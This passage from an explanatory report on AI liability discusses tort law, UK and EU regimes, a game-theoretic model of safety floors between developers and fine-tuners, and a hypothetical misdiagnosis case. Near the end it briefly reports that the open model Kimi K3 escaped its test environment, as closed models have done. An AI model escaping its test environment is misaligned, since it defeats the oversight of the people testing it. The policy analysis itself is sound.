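| Tesla | 33% | $42.6 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla argued that a pretrial agreement limited punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would have reduced the total to roughly $170 million. The plaintiffs read the limit as three times the full $129 million in compensation. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal, and no appeal court appears to have ruled by early December 2026.

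The verdict took more than six years and depended on a percentage no one could have predicted in 2019. Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation, as under Colorado's rule for hiring software. The punitive damages more than made up the difference here, but they require serious misconduct, so most victims could not count on them. Without them, the plaintiffs would have had to seek two thirds of their compensation from an individual driver, and Florida did not generally require drivers to insure against injuring other people.

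The Automated Vehicles Act would not have made Tesla answer for the harm. Autopilot required the driver to keep watching the road, so the car would not have counted as self-driving and McGee would have had no immunity. In Britain the victims would have relied on older rules. Drivers there must have unlimited insurance for injuries to others, so McGee's insurer would normally have paid the victims in full and could then have sought a contribution from Tesla.

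The Act does address one of the plaintiffs' complaints. It lets the government reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles and makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. Drivers who overestimate a system may stop watching the road while they are still legally required to.

### What makes naming a firm workable

Both British regimes name a professional firm, checked by a regulator, to answer for the system. Neither puts that duty on car owners or bank customers, who are members of the public and cannot inspect the system. In finance the duty falls on the deployer, because a bank can pass the regulator's check. A motorist can't, so for a private car it falls on the maker.

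| | Bank using AI | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm answers for | Regulated financial services | Driving, in the places and conditions the authorisation covers |
| Check beforehand | A licence for the firm; approval of its senior managers | Authorisation of the car; checks on repute, finances and competence |
| Who pays the victim first | The bank | The car's insurer |
| Evidence | The bank's own records; contractual access to its supplier's | Data that the scheme can require the firm to record and share |

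Licensing gives the named firm something to lose. A regulator can suspend a car's authorisation without waiting for an injured person to win a lawsuit, and it can refuse a firm with a bad record before anyone is hurt. But small firms may be unable to qualify. If every supplier of medical assistants needed a licence, the clinic would have fewer to choose from and might end up dependent on the same few companies as everyone else. The regime for critical third parties was created to manage that problem.

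Having the money to pay for harm matters as much. Banks must hold capital, and an industry-funded compensation scheme protects depositors and some other customers if a firm fails. Motorists must have insurance. Without these arrangements, which are much older than AI, a named firm could turn out to be judgment-proof, like Character Technologies. Checking a firm's finances only when it is authorised is a weaker safeguard, because a start-up that was sound then may have no money left five years later, when its cars are still on the road. The 2018 Act protects victims from this by making the insurer pay, but owners might lose the self-driving feature if nobody took over responsibility for the software.

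Whether the named firm can pass the cost to whoever caused the harm depends on access to data. In *Benavides*, Tesla had said it could not find important data from the crash, and an expert for the plaintiffs recovered them from the car's computer. Under the British scheme, the regulator can require the self-driving entity to record such data and share them, including with insurers. Banks are worse off. They have a right to some of their suppliers' records, but the FCA acknowledges that firms find it a "challenge" to judge whether a supplier's AI fits their own approach to risk, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*. A bank that cannot show why a model failed will struggle to recover anything from the developer, even if the contract allows a claim.

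General-purpose AI meets the condition of a defined activity least well. Driving has a start and an end, and a log can record whether the car or the person was in control. Finance has a statutory list of regulated activities. A foundation model has neither, and a law that made its developer answer for everything people do with it would cover poems, tax returns and advice on warfarin. For this reason, Reed and colleagues are cautious about drawing general lessons from vehicle regulation. Licensing a particular use would be more practical. Parliament could, for example, make supplying AI that answers patients' questions about their medicines a regulated activity and name the integrator as the answerable firm, provided it carried insurance and had a right to the developer's test results.

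Any such definition leaves similar products just outside it. Autopilot was close enough to self-driving for a driver to look away, but under British law he would still have been the driver. In finance, regulated firms told Mills that the rules limit how much they can personalise support, while a general chatbot can offer something close to personal advice without the same obligations. Naming an answerable firm adds to the cost of the licensed product, so it may push some people towards unlicensed products that nobody has agreed to answer for.

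## A model of what happens when only one firm is regulated

Making one firm answerable also changes how much care the other firms take. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, shows why with the example of an accident that would cost 100. Two parties, such as a driver and a cyclist, can each make the accident less likely.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Care plus expected loss |
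|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 15% | 15 |
| Cyclist only | 2 | 12% | 14 |
| Driver only | 3 | 10% | 13 |
| Both | 5 | 6% | 11 |

The total cost is lowest when both take care. But if the driver must pay for every accident, the cyclist expects full compensation for a damaged bicycle and gains nothing by spending 2 on care. Only the driver takes care, and the total cost is 13. Under a negligence rule, the driver takes care to avoid liability, so the cyclist bears her own losses and takes care too, which lowers the total to 11.

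The same reasoning applies to two firms in a supply chain. If the integrator pays every claim and the foundation developer pays none, the developer has as little reason to be careful as the fully compensated cyclist. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a similar problem with minimum safety standards and finds that a weak standard for the fine-tuner alone can make the final product less safe than no standard would. The paper, since published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, presents a mathematical model and uses no data from real firms.

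### The game without regulation

In the simplest version, a developer brings a model to some level of safety, a fine-tuner improves it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. (The fine-tuner could equally be an integrator that adapts the model.) The model needs six symbols:

- b0 is the level of safety when the developer hands over the model, and b1 is the level in the finished product. Safety starts at zero, and the fine-tuner cannot lower it.
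- c0 and c1 measure how expensive safety work is for each firm. The developer spends c0·b0² and the fine-tuner spends c1·(b1 − b0)², so each further improvement costs more than the last.
- r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, so the product earns r·b1.
- d is the developer's share of the revenue, between 0 and 1. The fine-tuner gets the rest.

The developer's profit is d·r·b1 − c0·b0², and the fine-tuner's is (1 − d)·r·b1 − c1·(b1 − b0)². If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

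The fine-tuner moves last, so its choice comes first in the calculation. Another unit of safety would earn it (1 − d)·r and cost it 2·c1·(b1 − b0), the rate at which its bill is rising. It stops when the two are equal:

b1 = b0 + (1 − d)·r/(2·c1).

The fine-tuner therefore adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives. The developer can predict this, so it knows that every unit of safety it adds will carry through to the final product and earn it d·r. Its own bill rises at the rate 2·c0·b0, and it stops at

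b0 = d·r/(2·c0).

Suppose that c0, c1 and r all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue evenly. The developer then chooses a safety level of 0.5/2 = 0.25, and the fine-tuner raises it by another 0.25 to 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.25² = 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

### A weak standard for the fine-tuner

Now suppose a regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49, just below the 0.50 it had already reached, and makes only the fine-tuner responsible. The developer can now count on the fine-tuner to reach 0.49 whatever state the model arrives in, so it invests nothing.

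Without the law, the fine-tuner would add only 0.25. The law makes it reach 0.49, at a cost of 0.49² = 0.2401. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it keeps about 0.005, which is still better than not taking part. The developer also receives 0.245 and has no costs. It has given up 0.005 in revenue to save 0.0625 in safety work, and the product is slightly less safe than before.

In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, because the developer's half of the revenue if it stops investing then exceeds the 0.1875 it would earn by continuing. A floor just above 0.375 would do more damage, reducing safety by about a quarter. The table compares this with other rules. The results for a floor of 1 on the fine-tuner alone and for a floor on the developer alone come from applying the paper's formulas to the same example.

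| Minimum standard | Developer's level (b0) | Final safety (b1) | Developer's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the fine-tuner | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the fine-tuner | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the fine-tuner | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

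With both floors in place, the developer has to reach 0.5 and has no reason to go further. The fine-tuner would prefer to stop at 0.75, but the law requires it to reach 1. Each firm then receives 0.5 in revenue and spends 0.5² = 0.25, so both earn more than they did without regulation.

Firms need a law to make them do something profitable because each firm's safety work also raises the other's revenue, and neither counts that gain when it decides how much to do. A single company that owned both businesses would choose 0.5 and 1. The two firms could promise each other these levels, but once the developer had reached 0.5, the fine-tuner would earn 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75 and only 0.25 by going on to 1 as promised. Stopping early would leave the developer with 0.125, so the developer would not invest enough to reach 0.5 in the first place. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation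 as a "commitment device".

A contract could achieve the same result if the parties could measure safety and enforce a promise about it. The regulator in the model can do both, and it isn't obvious why a court could not. In practice, though, the large model providers promise customers almost nothing in their standard terms about how safe the outputs will be.

### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove that for any positive values of c0, c1 and r, some floor below the unregulated level of safety would backfire, reducing safety, if it applied only to the fine-tuner. The proof assumes that costs have this squared form and that each firm gets some of the revenue. When the floor is just below the unregulated level, the developer loses almost no revenue by letting the fine-tuner do the minimum, and it saves much of its own costs. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot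 backfire, since a firm that complies is at least as safe as before. Laufer and colleagues also prove that raising both firms' levels slightly above what they would have chosen always leaves both better off.

In the full game, the firms bargain over d after the regulator announces the floors. If they choose the share that maximises their combined profit, the floor of 0.49 raises the developer's share from 50 to about 88 per cent. The developer invests 0.245, just enough to keep the fine-tuner from leaving the deal, and takes all the profit. Laufer and colleagues report that weak floors also backfire in simulations with other bargaining rules. Under John Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the two profits, the formulas give the developer about a quarter of the revenue. It then invests nothing, and each firm earns about 0.125, less than without regulation. Safety ends at 0.49 in both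 cases, but which firm gains from a weak standard depends heavily on how they bargain.

In a second version of the game, firms decide how much to spend on performance as well as safety. The researchers solved almost 50,000 such games by computer and again found floors that backfired. In another example, one developer supplied three fine-tuners in different fields, and a single floor for all three made two of the products less safe. Adding a floor for the developer prevented this. Real standards could easily have the same problem, because one product may already exceed a requirement that is demanding for another.

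In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer concludes from this that debates about which single actor is best placed to prevent harm miss the point. The table doesn't quite support that, because a strict floor on the fine-tuner alone achieves the same safety as floors on both firms. But it leaves the fine-tuner with no profit, so any unexpected expense would drive it out of the market. The better case for regulating both firms is that a regulator rarely knows whether its standard is weak or strict, and a floor on the developer limits the damage if the standard turns out to be weak.

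### Assumptions that could change the answer

In the model, safety is a single quantity, and a unit from the developer counts as much as a unit from the fine-tuner, so the developer can leave the work to the fine-tuner. In the clinic example, the integrator can make up for an AI model that often gets drug questions wrong by sending those questions to a pharmacist, but it probably can't make up for a foundation developer's failure to secure its servers. Where only the developer can do the work, a safety floor on the final product would give it a reason to do more if the integrator could not meet the floor alone, because otherwise there would be no product to sell.

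The assumption that a fine-tuner cannot reduce safety is false in some cases. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o much less safe by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples. If fine-tuning can undo the developer's safety work, a standard for the finished product becomes more valuable, and a standard for the developer alone becomes less valuable.

Equal costs are also unrealistic. Reed and colleagues observe that firms that customise models are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. If safety work cost the fine-tuner twice as much in the example, unregulated safety would be 0.375. A floor of 0.37 would still backfire. But the developer would have to invest about 0.07 to keep the fine-tuner in business, so a weak fine-tuner limits how much work the developer can pass on.

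The result also depends on customers paying more for a safer product. Regulation backfires by reducing safety that the market already provided, so it can do little harm where the market provided very little. The clinic's patients cannot tell how often the assistant gets drug interactions wrong, and the clinic may not know either, so even a low standard could help there. The risk of backfiring is greater where buyers test products carefully, as a large bank might.

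Enforcement in the model is perfect. A developer that doubted the regulator would catch a careless fine-tuner could not rely on the floor, and might keep investing in safety to protect its revenue. But the fine-tuner might also ignore the floor, so weak enforcement could raise or lower safety.

The model leaves out victims. The floors of 0.5 and 1 maximise the two firms' combined profits, and a regulator that also counted injuries would usually want more safety. The model also assumes the firms cannot go bankrupt after an accident, which matters little for a standard they must meet beforehand but a great deal for liability.

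### A later model without backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells several competing firms access to its AI. The AI reduces the firms' production costs but causes accidents, which become rarer with more safety training. The developer can pay for training that benefits all its customers, and each customer can pay for more of its own. In this model, requiring a minimum amount of safety work from either the developer or its customers never reduces the total amount.

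The difference comes largely from how the downstream firms respond. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, the fine-tuner adds a fixed amount of safety, so a developer that does less normally ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. The floor removes that penalty by making the fine-tuner fill the gap. Tsoy's firms aim for a target and make up whatever the developer left undone, so a floor below their target changes nothing. Timing also matters, because Tsoy's firms negotiate the developer's fee after it has done its safety work. A developer that does less has a less valuable model to sell and gets a lower fee.

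Tsoy's assumption about customers seems more realistic for common errors, since the benefit of further training usually shrinks as accidents become rare. It is less clear whose assumption about timing is more realistic. A developer sets its prices after training a model, as Tsoy assumes, but it may update the model long after a customer has signed, which is closer to the earlier game. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and, like Laufer and colleagues, assumes perfect enforcement. In Tsoy's model, the developer may do too little because it recovers only part of what its work is worth to customers, and a very strict floor could make firms give up on the AI or drive the developer out of the market.

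Regulating only one firm could therefore backfire, depending on how firms respond, but nobody seems to have tested this empirically yet. The AI Act could provide a test after December 2027, when its duties for hiring software are due to apply. If the effect is real, developers would cut back their own testing for hiring uses once their customers must meet the standard. Checking this would require records of what developers spend on safety for each use, which they do not normally publish.

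### Liability works differently from a floor

Once a firm meets a minimum standard, the regulator gives it no reason to do more. Under strict liability, whoever pays the damages saves money with every further reduction in accidents. Neither paper compares the two in a single model, but liability can be added to the worked example. Suppose each extra unit of safety saves 0.2 in expected damages, and the fine-tuner pays all the damages but can still make a profit. It now gains 0.7 from each unit, so it adds 0.35. The developer's incentives are unchanged, so it still provides 0.25, and total safety is 0.60. Making only the fine-tuner liable does not backfire here, because there is no fixed target that would let the developer do less without losing revenue.

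If the firms split the damages equally, each adds 0.30 and safety is again 0.60. The split matters more when their costs differ. If safety work cost the fine-tuner twice as much as the developer, final safety would be about 0.43 if the fine-tuner paid all the damages and about 0.48 if the developer did. This is consistent with the idea of the cheapest cost avoider.

Tsoy reaches a stronger conclusion, that dividing existing liability between a developer and its customers changes neither safety nor anyone's profits, because the developer raises its fee to cover its share. Adding new liability can increase safety, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, so firms are willing to invest less. This argument holds only if firms are solvent and can negotiate both the fee and the customer's safety work. A small integrator on standard terms can negotiate little of either, so where the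 law first places liability matters more.

Splitting damages weakens incentives because each firm considers only its own share when it decides how careful to be. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that firms using AI check its work too little whenever they bear less than the full cost of a failure, and stop checking altogether if they bear none of it. Shavell's negligence rule suggests a way to give both firms strong incentives. The developer would owe damages only if it had fallen short of a set standard of care, and the integrator would answer for everything else. The developer would meet the standard to avoid a large bill, and the integrator would take care because it expected to pay. But a court would have to know what the developer should have done, which is roughly the information a regulator needs to set a floor.

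In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh model whether developers or operators should be liable when an AI system produces false information. They find that the answer can vary as the technology develops, and that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. By that test, it would not be desirable to make a clinic liable if it has no practical way of checking the assistant's replies.

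Liability also gives a developer little reason to be careful if victims cannot prove its part in the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this is especially difficult because full information about firms' risk management is not public. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) gives the standard correction, which is to raise damages to offset the chance of escaping them. If victims could prove the developer's responsibility in only one case in four, the developer would have to pay four times the loss in that case to have the right incentive.

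No multiplier helps if the firm is judgment-proof. An integrator with assets of €500,000 has the same amount to lose from a €2 million accident as from a €20 million one. A minimum standard doesn't depend on the firm's assets, although someone has to check compliance before anyone is hurt. With liability, injured people often know about the harm before the state does. Still, a minimum standard is the more dependable incentive for an integrator that could not pay for the worst accidents. The developer might do less in response to the integrator's standard, and setting one for the developer as well would guard against that risk, much as British regulators now supervise both banks and their critical suppliers.

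## One accident under every regime: what the cases share and where they differ

A man of 45 opens a symptom-checking app on his clinic's website and types that his jaw and left arm ache. The app replies that he has probably strained a muscle and should rest. In fact he is having a heart attack. He survives with permanent damage to his heart, and the injury costs him €1 million in lost earnings and medical care.

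Four firms contributed to that reply. Suppose a court with all the evidence would divide the fault like this:

| Firm | What it did | Share of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation developer | Released a model that played down heart symptoms unless the patient mentioned chest pain, which ordinary medical tests would have revealed | 20% |
| Fine-tuner | Trained the model further on clinic notes that included very few heart attacks, which made the error more common | 20% |
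| Integrator | Built the app without a rule that sends possible heart symptoms to a nurse | 50% |
| Clinic | Ignored an earlier complaint about a similar reply | 10% |

The integrator has since gone bankrupt. It had no insurance, and nothing will be left for the patient. The other three firms can pay.

### Who bears the integrator's half

If liability is purely several, each firm owes only its own share. The patient collects €200,000 from the developer, €200,000 from the fine-tuner and €100,000 from the clinic. He bears the remaining €500,000.

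If all four firms are jointly and severally liable, he can collect the full €1 million from any one that can pay. If he collects from the developer, it can seek contributions from the others. Who bears the bankrupt firm's share depends on national law. The developer may have to bear all of it, or the solvent firms may split it in proportion to their own fault, which here is 20 to 20 to 10. If they split it, the developer would bear 20/50 of the €1 million in total, or €400,000.

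| Who finally bears the loss | Several only | Joint and several, shortfall stays with the developer | Joint and several, solvent firms share the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | €500,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Foundation developer | €200,000 | €700,000 | €400,000 |
| Fine-tuner | €200,000 | €200,000 | €400,000 |
| Clinic | €100,000 | €100,000 | €200,000 |
| Integrator | €0 | €0 | €0 |

Under several liability, the injured person bears the shortfall, despite being the only party that did nothing wrong. Joint and several liability shifts it to firms that were at fault, but one of them may pay three and a half times its share.

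Several liability also gives the solvent firms a reason to blame the bankrupt one, which has little reason to spend money contesting the claim. If they persuade the court that the integrator was 70 per cent at fault, the patient recovers €300,000 instead of €500,000. Under joint and several liability, the same argument would affect only how the firms later divide the cost among themselves.

### The patient's claim under six regimes

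The next table assumes that every EU duty already applies, that a court finds both the original and the fine-tuned model defective, and that the American case is in a state with several liability. It also extends two rules to medical apps. Colorado's rule of relative fault actually covers discrimination, and Britain names an answerable firm in advance only for activities such as banking and self-driving. In the table, the named firm is the integrator, which must carry insurance.

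| Regime | Who owed preventive duties | Who pays the patient | What he must prove | What he receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer: documentation. Integrator: all high-risk duties. Clinic: oversight and monitoring. Fine-tuner: usually only what its agreement with the integrator requires | Nobody | Nothing, because authorities enforce the Act | €0 |
| Product Liability Directive | None directly | The developer or the fine-tuner, each liable in full | A defect, the injury and the link between them, with help from disclosure and presumptions | €1 million |
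| US component liability | All four, under the general duty of care | The developer and fine-tuner for their shares; the clinic for its own carelessness | A defective model, or a supplier's substantial part in the app's design; the clinic's carelessness | €500,000 |
| Relative fault | Those that supply the tool: information. Clinic: notices and human review | Each solvent firm, for its own share | A violation, and enough about each firm's conduct to divide the fault | €500,000 |
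| Platform law | None for this app | Nobody | That the app wrote the reply, if a defendant claims a platform's protection | Depends on other law |
| Advance naming with insurance | The integrator; perhaps its critical suppliers | The integrator's insurer | That the app caused the injury | €1 million |

The AI Act imposes the most duties before the accident, but it does not compensate the patient. A symptom checker usually counts as high-risk under the Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing's update *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that most AI medical devices qualify automatically because they need an outside assessment under device law. Industry groups had asked for device law to be the only route to compliance, but the 2026 amendment kept both sets of rules and let the Commission remove duplicated requirements. Until the Act's high-risk duties for medical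 devices start in August 2028, most preventive duties come from device law.

The patient may not recover the €1 million under the European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024). Both model suppliers will blame the app's design, in particular the missing nurse, and claim the directive's defence for component makers. If the court accepts that defence, the only manufacturer left is the integrator, which is bankrupt. The clinic, if it is a distributor at all, can still avoid liability by naming the integrator. The patient would then have to sue the clinic for carelessness under national law, or hope that his country has a compensation fund.

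If the suppliers are liable, they owe him the clinic's €100,000 as well. Whether they can later reclaim it depends on national law, because the Directive's right of recourse covers only firms liable under it.

In the American case, the patient's main difficulty is evidence. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* finds that the harm from a health chatbot's dangerous advice can be plainly foreseeable even though nobody can trace it to a specific parameter or configuration. It suggests borrowing from American environmental law, which makes a contributor to pollution show that it should not pay. That would spare the patient much of the work of dividing the blame, but if each firm still owed only its share, the bankrupt firm's half would remain unpaid.

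Legal scholar Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" for negligence in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. If a model clearly falls short of the safe performance people can legitimately expect, the claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. A missed heart attack might not qualify, since doctors miss them too, but advising the man to go for a run would qualify more easily.

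Platform law is of little use here because the app wrote the reply. If it had displayed another patient's forum post instead, the integrator could probably have claimed the protection platforms get from liability for users' posts.

Advance naming comes closest to removing the shortfall. The insurer pays €1 million, recovers up to €500,000 from the other firms, and bears the half that its own customer caused. It has already collected a premium for that risk, and it could have charged less for an app with a nurse on call. The result would be much worse if the law named the clinic, as it names the bank in finance, without also requiring insurance. The clinic would pay €1 million and recover at most €400,000, so it would bear at least €600,000 despite having only a tenth of the fault.

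### When the able firm is also the answerable firm

In some of the cases, a single company or group trained the model, built the product and offered it to the public, as xAI and X did with Grok's images and Google did with its AI Overviews. In these cases, capacity-based and outcome-based accountability lead to the same defendant, so the choice between them matters little.

The patient may still go unpaid. Character Technologies, which trained its own model and ran its own app, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. If one company had held the first three roles in the heart-attack case and gone bankrupt, the patient would recover only the clinic's €100,000 under several liability. If separate firms had held those roles and one went bankrupt, the patient could still sue the others.

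Integration also affects the evidence, as Hopkins and colleagues show with a hypothetical hospital. A supplier updates the software that turns doctors' speech into text, and the new version mistranscribes some medical terms spoken with certain accents. The errors enter patients' records, and a second supplier's model, which uses those records to predict sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), begins to miss serious cases. The second supplier loses contracts without knowing why.

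If one company owns the whole chain, it can test updates together and release them in stages. But it has little reason to admit a fault or pay compensation, and it can blame the way the hospital uses the product. If the records platform is independent, it can see how the models change and how those changes affect patients, though it may be unable to correct either model. If there are many independent suppliers, the hospital can switch to another sepsis model, but switching won't help if the new model reads the same faulty records.

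A single owner makes it easier to decide who should answer for harm, but proving that anything went wrong can be harder. The disclosure rules in the Product Liability Directive are useful for this reason, even when nobody disputes which firm is responsible.

### Repairing the gap when they differ

Elsewhere, the firm that could most easily have prevented the harm is often not the one that has to answer for it, though each regime has some way of passing responsibility back to that firm.

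| Case | Firm best placed to prevent harm | Firm that answers | Main repair | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that rebrands or repurposes a system under the AI Act | Often the original vendor | The new provider | Information and technical access | The vendor has forbidden high-risk use |
| Product Liability Directive | The firm that introduced the defect | Any liable manufacturer | Recourse between firms | The firm at fault is bankrupt, or a contract limits recourse |
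| Hiring software in Colorado | The vendor for the method, the employer for its use | Both, by share | Notices, and limits on shifting fault by contract | One firm cannot pay |
| Model providers' contracts | The developer, for faulty updates | Usually the integrator | Insurance, if it can buy any | Low damages caps and AI exclusions |
| British banks | Often the model's supplier | The bank | Access rights and supervision of critical suppliers | Supervision covers disruption, not bad answers |
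| Self-driving cars in Britain | The self-driving entity | The entity to regulators; the insurer to victims | Compulsory insurance and shared data | The insurer cannot prove a claim against the maker |

Only some of these repairs could have prevented the heart attack. If the developer had warned that its model missed heart attacks without chest pain, the integrator could have added a rule for jaw and arm pain at little cost. The clinic could have passed on the earlier complaint. Recourse would only have moved money between the firms afterwards.

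For this to work, information has to pass in both directions. NTIA, a US government agency, recommends in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that developers tell deployers about intended uses and that deployers report back on changes and actual effects. Article 25(4) of the AI Act mostly covers information passed down the chain. The article extends to suppliers of inputs, as CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes, so it should cover the fine-tuner, whose training run is too small to make it a model provider.

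A warning does not help a firm that lacks the staff to understand it or the money to act on it, and the integrator here might still have chosen not to pay for a nurse. Insurance and outside assessment before sale guard against these problems. Supervision of suppliers matters most when hundreds of apps use the same model, because they may all overlook the same symptom.

### What happens if the developer publishes the weights

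Suppose the foundation developer posted its model's weights for anyone to download, and the fine-tuner took a copy without telling the developer. Before release, the developer could have tested the model on heart symptoms as well as a competitor that keeps its weights private could. After release, it can publish a corrected version and a warning, but it cannot replace the copies that people already have.

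Both EU laws relax their rules for open release, but on different conditions. Under the AI Act, the developer of an open model does not have to document it for authorities and integrators or, if the developer is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. To qualify, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the model's licence must allow free use, modification and distribution without monetisation, and its weights, architecture and usage information must be public. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so it excludes the most powerful open models.

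The Act also exempts many finished AI systems released as open source. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists this as one of four such provisions. The exemption would not cover the symptom checker, because it excludes high-risk systems.

The exemption described on the European Commission's *Article 53* page frees the developer from preparing documentation for integrators, but the open-source exception in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models. The developer could therefore owe a written agreement to a company it has never heard of. Only the integrator would know the agreement is needed, so in practice it would have to ask for it.

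If the developer qualifies for the Product Liability Directive's exemption for non-commercial open software, the patient can still collect €1 million from a commercial fine-tuner. If the fine-tuner is also a volunteer project, the only manufacturer left to claim against is the bankrupt integrator, and the patient receives nothing under the Directive. When the exemption applies, a victim's compensation depends on whether a commercial firm further down the chain can pay.

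A developer that releases its weights commercially gets no such exemption. It may have a defence if the harm resulted from a user's failure to install an update it had published. That defence would not cover the error over heart symptoms, which the model already contained on release.

The patient's heart damage is the same whether the software was free or sold, and Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that openness should not bring any immunity. American courts once protected charities from lawsuits because of the good they did, but later abandoned the idea. Choi thinks it is the same mistake to assume that a company can give away a dangerous model without taking reasonable care.

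Release is irreversible, which strengthens this argument because the developer has to find errors before publishing. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that pre-release reviews should include open models. It points out that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped its test environment much as closed models have, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

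By contrast, Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) warns that liability for downstream harm would damage open developers disproportionately. A company that sells access can add the expected cost of lawsuits to its price and cut off a reckless customer. A university that gives its model away can do neither, so even the €200,000 share in this case might deter it from publishing models. Open models also let small firms compete and outsiders study how models work. Stanford HAI therefore asks how much risk openness adds compared with closed models or existing technology, and suggests that some rules would work better if they applied further down the supply chain.

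AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects in particular to making developers answer for what others do with their models. The objection is strong when a stranger has removed the model's safeguards or retrained it for fraud. It is much weaker in the heart-attack case, because the fault was in the original model and the app used it for a foreseeable purpose.

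Negligence may suit open release better than strict liability, because a court can weigh the risk against the public benefit. The ALI Adviser, a legal publication, lists this ability to consider wider benefits among negligence's advantages in its summary of Ramakrishnan's article. Negligence can also cover the careless release of a model that has no defect. But the patient has to prove carelessness, which the Directive was designed to spare him.

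*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests that adequate warnings on open models could move responsibility towards the firms that use them. That is reasonable between businesses, which can read a warning and test for the problem. But a warning would not be enough under the Directive, and the patient never saw the one on the developer's download page.

Developers can also choose a middle course between publishing at once and publishing nothing. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a release that gives some users access while attackers are still shut out. A longer period of restricted access generally justifies equal or higher liability for the developer. If the delay does enough harm to everyone else, a shorter period with partial liability can be better. The model concerns AI that is useful for both attack and defence, so it applies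 only loosely to medicine, but a trial with a few hospitals could similarly expose the error while the developer could still correct every copy.

*Responsibility follows control* would place each duty on whoever controls the relevant decision. It would block a release only if product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. Nobody should have stopped this model's release under that test, because a nurse would have been enough to prevent the harm. But the developer controlled the decision to publish without medical tests, and a duty to run them would still leave it free to publish the weights afterwards.

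### Where the disagreements lie

Much of the argument about AI accountability is over how closely liability should track fault when a simpler rule would be more predictable. If the law names one firm, everyone knows in advance who must buy insurance, but that firm also answers for mistakes it did not make. Dividing liability by relative fault fits the facts better, but nobody knows the shares until a court decides them. Preventive duties involve a similar trade-off. The AI Act's compute threshold is predictable, but under it this fine-tuner can make a medical model worse without becoming a model provider.

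People also disagree about whether the law should focus on preventing harm or compensating for it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents liability as a financial reason to find risks before release. That works for a developer with assets to protect, but it had little influence on the integrator, which had the most to correct and almost nothing to lose. An article in Lawfare proposes combining liability with close monitoring of AI products before sale.

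A compensation fund can pay victims quickly without giving companies a reason to prevent harm. Nuclear operators already pay into a compulsory insurance pool, and a tax on each dose finances the American vaccine injury fund. Suppose 1,000 symptom-checking apps paid equally into a fund that covered one €1 million accident a year. Each would owe €1,000 a year whether or not it had a nurse on call. The injured patient would get the money quickly, but the fund would give no app maker a reason to hire a nurse. Charging riskier apps more would help, but someone would first have to measure the risk.

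The third dispute concerns small firms. If the fine-tuner has eight employees, a claim for the whole €1 million could ruin it even though it bears only a fifth of the fault. The patient could still sue the fine-tuner even if the integrator waived recourse. Exempting small firms would be worse for the patient, because a small company's mistake can injure someone as badly as a large one's. Compulsory insurance would protect both the patient and the firm better, although the premium would keep some small firms out of medicine.

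Large developers have the opposite complaint, that courts will make them pay for bankrupt customers simply because they are rich. A better reason for leaving them with part of the shortfall is that a developer selling access for medical use can require proof of insurance before it accepts a customer. The clinic can ask for the same proof before it buys the app, but the patient could do nothing to protect himself from the integrator's bankruptcy. This reasoning does not extend to a developer that published its weights, because it never chose the integrator and had no contract in which to demand insurance.
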